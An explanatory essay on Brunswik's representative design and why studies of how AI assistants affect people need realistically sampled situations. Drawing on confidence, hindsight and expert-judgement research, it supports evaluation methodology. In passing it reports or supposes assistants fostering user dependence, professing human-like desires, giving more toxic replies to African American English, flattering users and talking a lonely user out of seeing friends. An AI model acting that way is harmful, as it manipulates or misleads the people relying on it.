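# Sampling realistic situations when testing how people are affected by AI assistants

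## What representative design is and why it matters for studies of AI assistants

Representative design is a way of planning experiments in which researchers sample situations as carefully as they sample people. A situation is everything a participant faces: the problem, the stakes, the setting and the other options open to them. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued for the method from the 1940s until his death in 1955, most fully in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). His own experiments were mostly about vision, but the argument applies wherever researchers test people in a handful of situations and want to draw conclusions about many more. It clearly applies to research on AI assistants, because people ask them for help with everything from spelling to divorce.

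### The double standard

Psychologists know that they must test a fair number of people before generalizing about people, and that their choice of participants limits what they can conclude. Brunswik noticed that the same psychologists would show those participants only a few examples of something and then write as if the result held for everything of that kind. He called this a double standard and collected examples from research on judging people by their looks. One team had 274 judges assess only 12 children. A 1938 study showed 323 judges films of 15 students. In the most extreme case, a psychologist took a newspaper story as proof that judging character from appearance is futile. In the story, a crowd saw just two people on a stage, a railway president and a criminal, and could not tell which was which.

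In one of Brunswik's studies, 25 judges rated 46 photographed student soldiers on several traits, and he asked how closely the ratings of one trait tracked the ratings of another (a "halo effect"). For the judges' pooled ratings, the correlation was 0.62. The standard error of a correlation r, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to the next, is roughly (1 − r²)/√N. With the 46 soldiers as N, that comes to 0.09. The corresponding figure for the judges, which Brunswik calculated from their individual correlations, was 0.04. Adding a thousand judges would reduce the second figure but not the first. He suspected that sampling situations (here, the soldiers) mattered more than sampling people, because people are probably more alike than situations are.

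Kenneth Hammond, who studied under Brunswik at Berkeley, wrote in *Representative Design* (1998) that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects that they have sampled. An experiment on one convenient situation is still useful under this rule. For Brunswik, it supported a minimum statement of the form "at least under certain conditions", much as finding one wife who is taller than her husband proves that such couples exist but doesn't show how common they are.

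### Testing assistants with people

Representative design matters for testing AI only if the tests need to include people. Most safety tests of language models don't include them. A researcher sends the model a prompt and grades the reply. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argue that such tests miss a class of harm. Their example is a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student could still gradually develop a worrying dependence on the system.

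They find three faults in tests of the model alone. First, the tests are static, so they cannot detect effects that build up over many exchanges. Second, the tests assume that all users are alike, although people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adjust their replies to whoever seems to be asking. Third, the tests lack construct validity, which means they do not measure what they are supposed to measure. For instance, finding manipulative wording in a reply does not establish that it changed anyone's decision.

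The alternative is a human-interaction study, which measures what happens to people when they use an assistant. *ChatBench* (2025) provides direct evidence that the difference matters. It put the same questions to AI systems alone and to people working with them, and the conclusions changed significantly across subject areas and models. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026), a position paper, accepts that tests of single responses remain useful but argues that they are insufficient and that the existing interactive tests should not be treated as interchangeable.

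A study that has a person use an assistant still has to decide what the person should do with it. Ibrahim and colleagues call for realistic scenarios. A scenario is a written description of a situation that the researcher gives to a participant or a model. They build theirs from the user's aim and the way the user works with the system. They divide the first into deliberate misuse, harm to the user, and unintended harm to somebody else, and the second into five modes, which range from delegating a whole task to open-ended chat. The users in the test can be live participants, people whose past conversations appear in chat logs, or simulated users, which are language models or scripts that play the part of a person.

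This is useful for showing what can happen, but it doesn't show how often, which was the point of Brunswik's demand. Current practice is some way from meeting that demand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how far people rely on AI advice, cautions that fictitious tasks may not represent real situations, especially when crowd workers (people who do small paid jobs online) carry them out with little at stake.

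### Tied and untied features

Brunswik opposed systematic design, the method most people learn as the standard experiment. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes it as one in which the researcher picks one or a few features, varies them according to a plan, and holds the rest constant or lets them vary at random. Researchers value this design for its internal validity, which is confidence that the feature they varied caused the effect. It sometimes sacrifices external validity, which is whether the effect holds outside the study. Defenders of the design usually argue that an effect with an uncertain cause is not worth generalising.

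Brunswik objected to more than artificial surroundings. Features of the world are correlated, and he thought that systematic design distorts those correlations in one of two ways.

An experiment can make features vary together that normally vary separately. In the Galton bar experiment, a classic test of eyesight, an observer compares the lengths of the two halves of a bar. Both halves are equally far from the eye, so the longer half always casts the longer image on the retina. Because physical length and retinal length correlate perfectly, the results can't show which one the observer is responding to.

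An experiment can also separate features that normally go together. A factorial design does this by testing every combination of a few levels of each feature equally often. Brunswik's example is a study of rats pulling strings, which had five features at three levels each and used one rat for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Because every combination occurs equally often, the correlations among the five features are all exactly 0, even if the features are correlated in a rat's normal life. Some of the combinations may be impossible outside the experiment. Brunswik pointed out that correlations of exactly 1 or 0 are rare in nature.

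Both mistakes are easy to make with an AI assistant. If a researcher writes the assistant's answers so that every correct one is confident and every wrong one is hesitant, nobody can tell whether participants followed the tone or recognised the truth. If the researcher instead crosses tone with correctness in equal numbers, half the confident answers are wrong. Participants who trust them look gullible, though trusting a confident answer may be sensible with a real assistant that is usually right when it sounds sure. The scenario map above could lead to the same mistake. Its three kinds of harm and five modes make fifteen cells, and a study with equal numbers in each would present plotting an attack as often as over-relying on a sympathetic chatbot, as if the two were equally common.

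Brunswik proposed leaving the bundle intact, measuring every feature in it, and separating the features afterwards with statistics. His main tool was partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things are related after removing what each shares with a third. Dhami and colleagues note that such techniques have problems of their own. The most serious is that they cannot remove the influence of a feature nobody measured, a problem that random assignment addresses. Defenders of representative design therefore have to show that, for the question at hand, keeping the bundle intact matters more than protection against unmeasured features.

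### The lens model

Brunswik cared about the bundles because of his theory of how people cope with uncertainty. People can rarely observe directly what they need to know, so they infer it from cues that are right more often than not. He drew this as a lens, with lines that fan out from the hidden fact to a set of cues and converge again on the person's judgement.

Dhami and colleagues explain the model with a bail hearing. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether the defendant will abscond, but has only cues to go on, such as the defendant's age, the charge, and whether he or she has a home and family in the area. Each cue is fallible, since some people with no permanent address turn up for trial and some with a settled home abscond. Over many cases, the correlation between a cue and the outcome is the cue's validity. The correlation between a cue and the judge's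 decisions shows how much weight the judge gives it. The correlation between the decisions and the outcomes, which Brunswik called achievement, shows how well the judge does.

The cues also overlap. Men may face certain charges more often than women do, so a judge who knows the charge already knows something about the defendant's sex. This overlap lets people manage when information is missing. If the file has nothing on community ties, a judge who believes that older defendants tend to be more settled can use age instead. Brunswik called this substitution vicarious functioning and considered it central to how people cope. In an experiment where every file is complete and every cue is independent of the others, judges have no occasion to substitute one cue for another, so the results cannot reflect this behavior.

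A cue's validity is a property of an environment, so researchers have to measure it there. Brunswik reports early figures from a student, Stanford Seidner, who took random points in magazine photographs and checked how well various cues predicted real distance. Height in the picture correlated with distance at about 0.6, the number of things in between at about 0.4, and brightness at about 0.2. The samples were small (75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue), and Brunswik expected the numbers to change.

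Someone reading an assistant's answer is in much the same position as the judge. The hidden fact is whether the answer is right, and the cues include its tone, its length and whether it names sources. How well each cue predicts a right answer, its validity, depends on the assistant and on the questions people ask it. Researchers who write the answers themselves set these validities, often without noticing. People also substitute other evidence when the cues aren't enough. A person who cannot judge an answer about tax may ask a cousin, search the web or rephrase the question, and a study that removes those options doesn't measure ordinary reliance.

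### One student, four weeks

Brunswik tested the method on size constancy, the ability to see a distant bus as large even though its image on the retina may be smaller than that of a coin in the hand. In 1944 he published a study of how well this works in daily life. According to Dhami and colleagues, an experimenter periodically followed one university student through her normal routine over four weeks. At random intervals the experimenter asked her to stop and attend to whatever she was looking at. She estimated how large the object really was, how large it appeared as an image, and how far away it was. She gave the size estimates in different frames of mind, including first impression and considered judgement. As a check, the experimenter made estimates from the same spot and then took measurements. Brunswik had chosen the questions in advance, but not the objects she was asked about.

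Dhami and colleagues put the number of situations at 180, but Brunswik's later account gives 174. He analysed the 93 in which the object the participant was looking at lay at right angles to her line of sight. He used logarithms because the sizes varied so much. Her estimates of real size correlated with the measured sizes at about 0.99, and at 0.98 after he controlled for retinal size. Her estimates of retinal size were much less accurate, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.85.

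The correlation of 0.99 is so high partly because the objects varied so much in size. The largest was around 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and over that range, errors of a factor of three or four, which the student made a few times, barely lower the correlation. Brunswik acknowledged this. But the student's surroundings did contain that range, and a laboratory test with a narrow range of sizes would have produced a lower correlation even if she had judged sizes equally well.

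Across the 93 situations, the objects' real size and retinal size correlated at 0.70. The Galton bar forces that correlation to 1 and a factorial design forces it to 0, so neither experiment would have matched the conditions the student met in daily life. When Brunswik left out objects smaller than 10 centimetres, the correlation dropped to 0.14, which shows that the result can depend heavily on which situations a researcher includes.

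He also used the sample to check two textbook effects. Observers in laboratories reliably overestimate vertical lines compared with horizontal ones. The student's estimates for 25 vertical and 57 horizontal objects showed no such effect, and even a slight trend the other way, though 25 objects are too few to settle the matter. The estimates did fit Weber's law, under which errors of judgement grow in proportion to the size judged.

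The study is weak evidence about people in general because it tested only one student and an experimenter, whose estimates were similar to the student's. Brunswik admitted that it took an almost inordinate amount of work. In a later chapter on the method, Hoffrage and Hertwig quote his modest claim that the sample of situations might not be perfectly representative of "life" but was more representative than any laboratory design could be.

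### Ways to get a representative set

Every version of the method starts from a reference class, the population of situations to which the researcher wants to apply the result. This class is harder to define than it sounds. Dhami and colleagues describe three ways Brunswik proposed to proceed once it is defined. He preferred to draw situations at random from the class, in numbers large enough to reflect it. In practice, this requires a sampling frame, which is a list or record to draw from, such as a court's files or an archive of chat logs. The 1944 study had no such list, so it sampled moments in the day.

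His second route, which he called canvassing, covers the variety of the class without random draws, for example by filling quotas or using whatever situations are readily available. He thought this gave only a "primitive type of coverage". The remaining option is to study every situation in the class, which he recognised might be infeasible. He also accepted hybrids. In one experiment on faces, he and a colleague made schematic drawings by combining features factorially, then left out the combinations that looked unreal.

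Hammond asked whether this could be done for judgements harder than size, and distinguished substantive from formal sampling. Substantive sampling takes real cases with their content intact, as Brunswik did. Formal sampling builds cases in the laboratory, which can be invented as long as they keep the statistical properties of real ones: the number of cues, what values they take and how often, how they correlate with each other, and how well each predicts the outcome.

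A 1987 study described by Dhami and colleagues shows what representative design involves. Hammond and his co-workers asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways from ten cues, including lane width. They took eight of the cues from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes of the roads. They used each highway's accident rate over seven years as the correct answer. With these statistics, they could present the same roads as film strips, bar graphs or formulas and see whether the engineers reasoned differently.

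Formal sampling suits AI research well because a researcher who writes the cases can deliberately vary one feature and keep the others as they are in real life. The researcher still needs field data first, to learn how often an assistant's answers are wrong in actual use and how confident the wrong ones sound, so that the test answers can match.

### What "ecological validity" means

Researchers today usually discuss these matters by saying that a study has, or lacks, ecological validity. Brunswik originally coined the phrase to mean the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates, as when height in a picture predicts distance. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace how writers merged this idea with representative design and then came to use both terms vaguely. They found one influential definition about whether participants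 experience the surroundings that the investigator thinks they do, another about resemblance to everyday life, and a third, from clinical testing, about whether test scores predict how patients will manage at home.

Their main complaint is that most of these uses leave "real world" undefined, so anyone can criticize almost any experiment for lacking ecological validity. They want researchers to name the particular context they want to know about. Hammond more bluntly called the real world "an absurd concept". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on ecological validity agrees that people use the term as a "checkbox" for their own work and a "cudgel" against other people's, but accepts changes in a term's meaning as ideas develop. The confusion continues. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, a commentary on a 2019 article, supports the article's aims but points out that the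 article uses both of Brunswik's terms in a sense he did not give them.

Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, gives the best defence of using the term in both senses. He credits the newer sense, whether findings generalise beyond the laboratory, to the psychologist Martin Orne. He considers both senses legitimate because an experiment generalises if the cues in it are as valid as they are outside, so the older sense determines the newer one. This argument fits the case of the confident assistant exactly, but it seems less convincing for features that are not cues to anything. An experiment could reproduce the validity of every cue in an assistant's answers and still give misleading results because the participants had nothing to lose or nobody else to ask.

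AI researchers have adopted the looser sense of "ecological validity". When Ibrahim and colleagues credit chat logs with "unparalleled ecological validity", they mean that the conversations really took place. It is clearer to call Brunswik's correlation "cue validity" and to use "external validity" for whether a result holds outside the study.

### What a study of an AI assistant would have to sample

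Brunswik's objects varied in size and distance. Conversations with an assistant vary in more ways than that, and at least these would have to appear in a sample roughly as they do in use:

- The topic, in the proportions in which people raise it and not in the proportions that interest researchers.
- The stakes. A participant who advises a fictional patient about surgery loses nothing by being wrong.
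- The state the user is in: frightened, lonely, in a hurry, well informed or out of their depth.
- The length of the conversation and the history behind it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which some troubling behaviour, such as a model professing human-like desires, appeared only after several turns.
- The wording, with the omissions, mistakes and dialect of the person who typed it. The same authors point to evidence that models respond with more toxicity to African American English than to Standard American English.
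- The alternatives. Someone without the assistant might have phoned a friend, searched the web, seen a doctor or done nothing. In an experiment these become the comparison condition, which is what participants who do not get the tested assistant do instead.

The assistant belongs on the list as well, since a mock-up with scripted answers may behave unlike any product that people use.

Proportions matter because they let researchers say how often something happens. Brunswik, in a passage reprinted by the Brunswik Society (2022), says that representative sampling brings in the occasional major failures while giving full credit to the favourable cases. Scenarios that researchers chose because they looked dangerous can show that an assistant can do harm, but not how often it does, which a regulator or developer deciding whether to restrict a feature will usually want to know.

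A representative study also needs to preserve how the items on the list occur together. Somebody who asks about chest pain at three in the morning is likely to be frightened, write badly, have a great deal at stake and have few people to call, all at once. If a researcher drew the topic, mood, wording and alternatives independently, each from its own realistic distribution, most of the people with chest pain in the sample would be calm and able to reach a doctor. Each element would be realistic, but the sampling would still separate variables that are linked in life, which is the untying that Brunswik described.

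## Evidence from psychology that the choice of test items changes the result

Brunswik argued on theoretical grounds that researchers should sample situations. As Dhami and colleagues note, he had no experiments that compared a representative design with a systematic one. If the two designs gave the same results, the considerable work his method requires would be unnecessary. Psychologists have since compared them in several fields, and the clearest results come from quiz questions.

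### Confidence in general knowledge

By the 1980s, psychologists had run many experiments in which people seemed to overestimate their knowledge. Typically, participants read a question with two possible answers, such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, then pick one and rate their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 80% of the time. Warnings and rewards did little to help, and many researchers concluded that human reasoning was at fault.

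Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the results of confidence studies depended on how the questions were chosen. They knew of no such study that had drawn its questions at random from a defined population, so they ran one. They listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and formed all 300 possible pairs. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz said which city in each pair was larger and how sure they were. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

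On the randomly sampled city questions, the students' average confidence was 70.8% and they got 71.7% right. On the selected questions, their average confidence was 66.7% but they got 52.9% right, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 97 new students and a new sample of cities, overconfidence was 2.8 points on the city questions and 15.4 points on the selected ones.

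Their explanation rests on cue validity, which they measure as a percentage, whereas Brunswik used a correlation. It is the percentage of pairs in which a cue points to the right answer, counting only pairs where the cue favors one option. Someone who doesn't know the populations of two German cities may know that only one of them has a football team in the top division. Among the 65 cities, the one with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who picks that city and reports 91% confidence is reasoning well, and will be right about 91% of the time on a random sample of such pairs.

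Now suppose that a quiz writer likes surprises, and that in half of these pairs the city without a team is larger. The same person, reasoning the same way, will get half of them right and look overconfident by 41 points. Quiz writers do tend to choose such questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that they are likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because almost everyone gets it wrong, and unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

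After each block of 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had got right. Their estimates were too low by about one answer on average for the selected questions, but by about nine for the city questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues think that people judge a single answer from what they know about cities, but their total score from what they know about tests, which are usually tricky. Participants in a study of an AI assistant may likewise expect trick answers that they would not expect at home.

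### Whether selected questions are merely harder

The selected questions were also much harder than the city questions. People are generally more overconfident on hard sets of questions and tend to be underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. In 1992 the psychologists Griffin and Tversky argued that this effect could account for the whole result. Gigerenzer and colleagues had already picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones and found the same overconfidence on them. That rules out the topic as the explanation but leaves difficulty as a possible one, because they had chosen those 50 questions by difficulty.

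Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, answered with a much larger comparison of 95 data sets from selected questions and 35 from representative ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but average accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the representative ones. Overconfidence was therefore 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the representative ones, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

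To control for difficulty, Juslin and colleagues matched the representative sets on which people got less than 70% right with selected sets of equal accuracy. Both groups averaged 65% correct. Overconfidence was 10 points on the 29 selected sets and 5 points on the 12 representative ones. On these figures, difficulty explains only part of the gap, and random sampling does not remove overconfidence on hard questions. The studies also differed in many other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. About half of the representative sets came from their own laboratory.

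They also questioned whether the hard-easy effect reveals much about reasoning, because part of the effect is arithmetic. On a scale that starts at 50%, someone who gets half the answers right cannot come out underconfident, and someone who gets them all right cannot come out overconfident. The overconfidence score is also calculated from accuracy, so an unlucky run of questions lowers accuracy and raises the score. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own representative data for both problems, the hard-easy effect shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when the effect must appear and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. If so, researchers can't use it to distinguish people who reason badly from people who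 reason well.

A cleaner test keeps the sampling procedure the same and changes only the difficulty. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports such a test, which Hoffrage had run years earlier with 100 students in Salzburg. He generated pairs from a list of 286 famous people. The students judged who was born earlier in one set of pairs and who lived longer in another. They got 73.5% of the birth questions right and 57.1% of the lifespan questions. Overconfidence was 3.3 points on the easier set and 5.2 on the harder one. If difficulty alone determined overconfidence, the 16-point drop in accuracy should have raised it by far more than 2 points.

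The choice of questions can even reverse a result. Across 16 experiments with two-choice questions, Koriat (2018) found that confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones on questions that most people get right, but less often on questions that most people get wrong. He argues that people are well adapted to reality, so a representative sample contains mostly questions that most people get right. A researcher who collected popular misconceptions would find that confident answers were more likely to be wrong. For the same reason, the choice of questions could reverse the result of an experiment on when people should trust their own judgement over an AI adviser's.

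### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning how something turned out, that one would have predicted it. Dhami and colleagues describe experiments on it that the psychologist Anders Winman published in 1997. He gave participants questions such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy, told them the answer, and then asked which country they would have chosen without being told. He used one set of questions about countries drawn at random from a defined class, and another set that was selected rather than random.

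In the first experiment, 42% of the selected questions produced hindsight bias, compared with 29% of the representative ones. The contrast was larger when he counted participants. Fourteen of 20 were more accurate in hindsight than in foresight on the selected questions, but only 3 of 20 on the representative ones. In a later experiment with up to 300 questions per person, the bias disappeared on representative questions when the same people answered both before and after learning the answers. Earlier attempts to eliminate it had mostly failed, so this is a large effect for a change of questions.

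### Expert judgement

The evidence from expert judgement is much less clear-cut. Researchers in this field show an expert a series of cases, record the decisions, and use statistics to estimate which cues the expert relied on and how heavily. The strictest test of whether the choice of cases matters has the same people judge both artificial and representative cases. Dhami and colleagues found only two published tests of this kind.

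In 1978 Phelps and Shanteau asked seven livestock experts to rate the breeding quality of 64 hypothetical pigs from written descriptions, which combined eleven cues in a factorial design. Two months later the same experts rated eight pigs from photographs. The analysis suggested that they used nine to eleven cues when rating the descriptions and fewer than three when rating the photographs.

The experts may have judged both sets in much the same way, so the results don't show that artificial cases make experts look more thorough than they are. Eight cases are far too few to detect reliance on eleven cues. Cues also overlap in real animals, so one cue can stand in for several in the statistics even if the expert looked at them all.

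The other strict test, by Moore and Holbrook in 1990, used cars. In its first study, 62 business students rated how likely they were to buy each of 18 imaginary cars whose five features varied independently. They also rated versions of these cars whose features went together plausibly. The students gave two of the features different weights in the two sets. But the weights from each set predicted their ratings of other cars equally well, so the difference had little practical effect.

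Four of seven looser comparisons suggest that the choice of cases makes a difference. When 18 judges in San Diego set bail in invented cases, three of the four cues significantly affected their decisions. When researchers observed five of those judges setting bail in 105 real cases, only one cue did. Researchers who studied pay arbitrators, family doctors and visitors to shopping centres concluded that the choice of cases made no difference. The shopping-centre researchers based this on the same cue having the greatest weight for both invented and real centres. However, they found four significant cues for invented centres and ten for real ones, the opposite of the result with the pigs.

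Representative sampling may matter least in perception, Brunswik's own field, where the few direct comparisons found little or no difference. Dhami and colleagues suggest that this is because perception tends to produce many small errors, while reasoning produces a few large ones. If they are right, a researcher who picks unrepresentative reasoning problems will get a badly distorted result. This is speculation, but most requests to AI assistants are closer to reasoning than to perception.

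Good comparisons are scarce partly because researchers who say they use Brunswik's method have often failed to follow it. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of how people weigh cues, 74 of which cited Brunswik or later work in his tradition. In 32 of these 74, the researchers used real cases. They drew the cases at random or by a similar method in 12 of the 32, and did not report how they chose them in another 12.

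In the remaining 42 studies, the researchers wrote the cases themselves. Thirty-three used a factorial design, which removes the natural correlations among the cues, and none of these screened out unrealistic combinations. Only three of the 42 combined the cues representatively. Researchers outside the tradition did slightly better, with seven representative sets in 56 studies.

Part of the explanation is effort, since researchers have to measure how the cues are related in real situations. Statistical convenience also played a part, because the separate weight of each cue is easier to estimate when the cues are uncorrelated. Methodological guides by Brunswik's own followers advised researchers to reduce or remove the correlations. A researcher's stated commitment to realistic situations is therefore weak evidence that a study contains them.

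### The reference class

The quiz experiments seem to show that overconfidence largely goes away when researchers sample questions at random. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design*, found that this depends on the population cutoff for the cities in the quiz. Ten Austrian students compared pairs of American cities drawn at random from the 75 with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and another ten compared pairs drawn at random from the 32 with more than 400,000.

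| Cities sampled | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200,000 inhabitants | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| Over 400,000 inhabitants | 73.6% | 61.5% | 12.1 points |

Each group had only ten students, but Hoffrage reports the same pattern for 40 more students in versions of the experiment that controlled how often they could compare a familiar city with an unfamiliar one. Their overconfidence was close to zero with the longer list and between 9 and 10 points with the shorter one.

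The shorter list was harder partly because a useful cue worked less well on it. Austrians who have heard of only one of two American cities can guess that the one they know is larger. That guess was right in about 77% of such pairs on the longer list and 69% on the shorter one. The students were more confident on the shorter list even though it was harder. Hoffrage had predicted that they might be, because a list of very large cities contains more familiar names.

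Hoffrage and Hertwig use six imaginary objects, labelled A to F from largest to smallest, to show why a cue's validity depends on the cut-off. Suppose the objects are cities and only A and C have an airport. The rule is to guess that the city with the airport is larger, and it applies only when exactly one of the two has an airport. There are eight such pairs, because A and C can each be compared with the four cities that have no airport. The rule is wrong only for C against B, so the cue's validity is 7/8. The table shows how the validity changes as the cut-off rises and the smallest cities drop out one at a time.

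| Cities in the class | Pairs where the rule applies | Right | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| A to E | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| A to D | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| A to C | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Nothing about the cities or the person guessing has changed. Each time a small city without an airport is removed, the person loses two easy correct guesses, one comparing that city with A and one comparing it with C. The one wrong guess remains until C itself is removed.

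A similar effect occurs with real cities. Hoffrage and Hertwig calculated the validity of twelve cues to the size of German cities, using cities above 100,000 inhabitants and then only those above 300,000. With the higher cut-off, the validity of the intercity railway station cue fell from 77% to 0%. The validity of the other eleven cues changed by about 10 points on average, and a few became more valid. The 1991 experiment used the 100,000 cut-off, and Hoffrage admits that he and his co-authors had not seen how validity depends on the size of the class.

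The cut-off can also decide which of two methods looks better. In a computer simulation that Hoffrage and Hertwig describe, one rule picked whichever city the simulated person recognised, and another picked the city that came to mind more easily. The second rule beat the first by 70% to 62% on the ten largest German cities, but by only one percentage point on the 83 largest. A researcher who ranked two AI assistants on a narrow set of questions could be misled in the same way.

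Even people's responses to a single item can depend on what else is in the set. Hoffrage asked students which American cities they knew something about beyond the name. Students who saw only the 32 largest cities said they knew something about 34% of them. Other students, who saw those 32 cities in a list of 75, said they knew something about 54% of the 32. He thinks people adjust their standard for "knowing something" to the range of cities in front of them.

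Hoffrage and Hertwig say they don't know how to find the right reference class and doubt that logic can determine it. A representative sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 500 largest, and of the ten largest. Insurers have the same problem when they estimate a customer's chance of dying within ten years, because the estimate depends on whether they group the customer by age, job, health, diet or some combination of these.

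They offer some practical ways around this problem. Researchers can choose a class small enough to use in full, such as all African states, or build an artificial world and control what participants learn about it. They can also measure how often people come across particular things in newspapers or e-mail, or take the items from participants' own days, as Brunswik did in 1944.

The result of random sampling therefore depends on which population researchers sample from. Both groups of Austrian students saw random samples, but a researcher who had tested only one group could have reported either that people judge their own knowledge well or that they badly overrate it, depending on the group. In a study of an AI assistant, the population might be all conversations, only those about health, or only those in which the user is about to act on the answer. Each could yield a different rate of harm,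 even if the sampling were perfectly random. The researcher has to define the population and explain why it is the right one for the decision that the result will inform.

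## Objections to representative sampling, and how many situations a study needs

Brunswik called his method a "formidable task in practice" and thought doing it properly would take large teams, because the features that might matter are practically unlimited. Later critics argued that many good studies don't need representative situations. Whether a study needs them, and how many situations it needs, depends on what the researcher wants to establish.

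### Cost and relevance

Brunswik soon looked for a less laborious method than following a student around for four weeks, and in later experiments he used photographs. Dhami and colleagues report that the psychologist Julian Hochberg objected that still pictures leave out the cues people get from movement, and that Brunswik had not drawn the pictures at random. In 1955, Ernest Hilgard made the broader criticism that representative designs were "no more foolproof" than systematic ones. Brunswik published a short reply, which Dhami and colleagues consider insufficient, and died that July.

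Hilgard's objection has some force, because a random sample is only as good as the reference class it is drawn from. The quizzes about American cities showed this, and Brunswik conceded that his 1944 study had no precisely defined class. But the sampling of people is imperfect too. Psychologists rarely choose participants at random. They usually recruit whichever students are available and assign them at random to conditions, yet they still accept that it matters who takes part. A researcher who names a reference class at least gives critics something definite to dispute.

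The cost has also fallen. Dhami and colleagues point out that researchers can now use computers and film to capture and reproduce real surroundings. Formal sampling, in which researchers build cases with the statistical properties of real ones, lets them work in the laboratory again, although the psychologist Berndt Brehmer warned that it was "no easy road to success". Features can be combined in very many ways, and researchers have to decide which combinations are worth studying. With AI assistants, part of the work is already done because the conversations exist as text. Getting access to them and finding out the users' circumstances is harder.

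Mats Björkman raised a different objection in 1969. He thought that samples should be deliberately biased towards whatever matters most for people's adaptation to the world, rather than reflect how often situations occur. Dhami and colleagues believe that this dilutes Brunswik's idea, but Björkman's concern is serious for research on harm. If 1% of conversations with an assistant involve a user in crisis, a random sample of 200 conversations would include about two of them, too few to learn much from.

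Survey researchers usually solve this by sampling the rare group heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose crises make up 1% of conversations, and a researcher studies 100 crisis conversations and 100 ordinary ones, each drawn at random from its own group. If the researcher finds harm in 20 of the first and 1 of the second, the raw rate is 21 in 200, or 10.5%. Weighting each group by how common it is gives 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.2%. The study then has enough crisis conversations to examine and still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. The researcher can therefore prioritize relevance when choosing the sample, but still needs to know how common each group is to interpret the results.

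### Experiments that estimate no rate

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics often fault artificial experiments for failing to predict what happens outside the laboratory, when many experimenters never meant to predict that. Some want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen inside the laboratory. Others want to show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. Artificiality can also strengthen a conclusion. If people accept an assistant's wrong answer even when the right one is on the desk in front of them and they earn a bonus for accuracy, it is reasonable to expect them to accept it when they are tired and have nothing to check it against.

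Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thought Mook had conceded too much. In his view, imitating real life can make an experiment worse at testing a theory. He gives the example of a driver who finds the freeway wet and supposes that it has rained, though somebody may have washed the road. Wet streets in the next town closely resemble the wet freeway, but either rain or street cleaning could explain them. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much better evidence of rain, even though they look nothing like a freeway, because street cleaners don't wash treetops.

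Chow's example from psychology is Saul Sternberg's work on memory in the 1960s. Participants memorised one, two or four digits, then saw a single digit and said whether it had been among them. If people compare the single digit with all the memorised digits at once, their response time should not depend on how many there are. If they go through the memorised digits one at a time and stop at a match, response time should rise with the number of digits, but only half as steeply when the digit was in the set as when it wasn't. If they go through all of them one at a time even after finding a match, it should rise equally steeply in both cases. Hardly anyone does this task in daily life, but it lets researchers distinguish three theories that they couldn't tell apart by observing ordinary remembering.

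This defence covers only some of the reasons for running experiments. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* accepts that a test of a theory need not have external validity, but argues that external validity matters when researchers use experiments to document phenomena, develop theories or advise policymakers. The paper also describes the "mutual-internal-validity problem", which experimental economists have long recognised. Researchers build a theory to explain the results of their experiments, then design similar experiments to test it. The theory and the experiments can then fit each other very well, even if the theory explains little outside them.

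Claims about the safety of AI assistants include all of these kinds, and the situations a study needs depend on which kind of claim it tests. The claims in this table are invented.

| Claim | What it says | What the situations must provide |
|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot can talk a lonely user out of seeing friends | Something can happen | One well-documented case |
| People follow confident answers because they take confidence as a sign of accuracy | A theory is right | Conditions in which rival explanations predict different results |
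| Flattering replies make users less willing to apologise | A feature has a general effect | Varied situations, with the effect checked in each |
| One in 50 people who ask about symptoms puts off seeing a doctor as a result | Something happens at a certain rate | A random sample from a defined class, or known weights |
| The new version misleads fewer users than the old one | One rate is lower than another | The same, for both versions |
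| The assistant is safe for users in crisis | A rate is close to zero | A large random sample of crises, and a deliberate search for failures |

Mook's argument fully protects claims like the first two, but it does not protect the last three. If a developer says that a product never does something, a single case is enough to refute the claim, no matter how the researcher found it.

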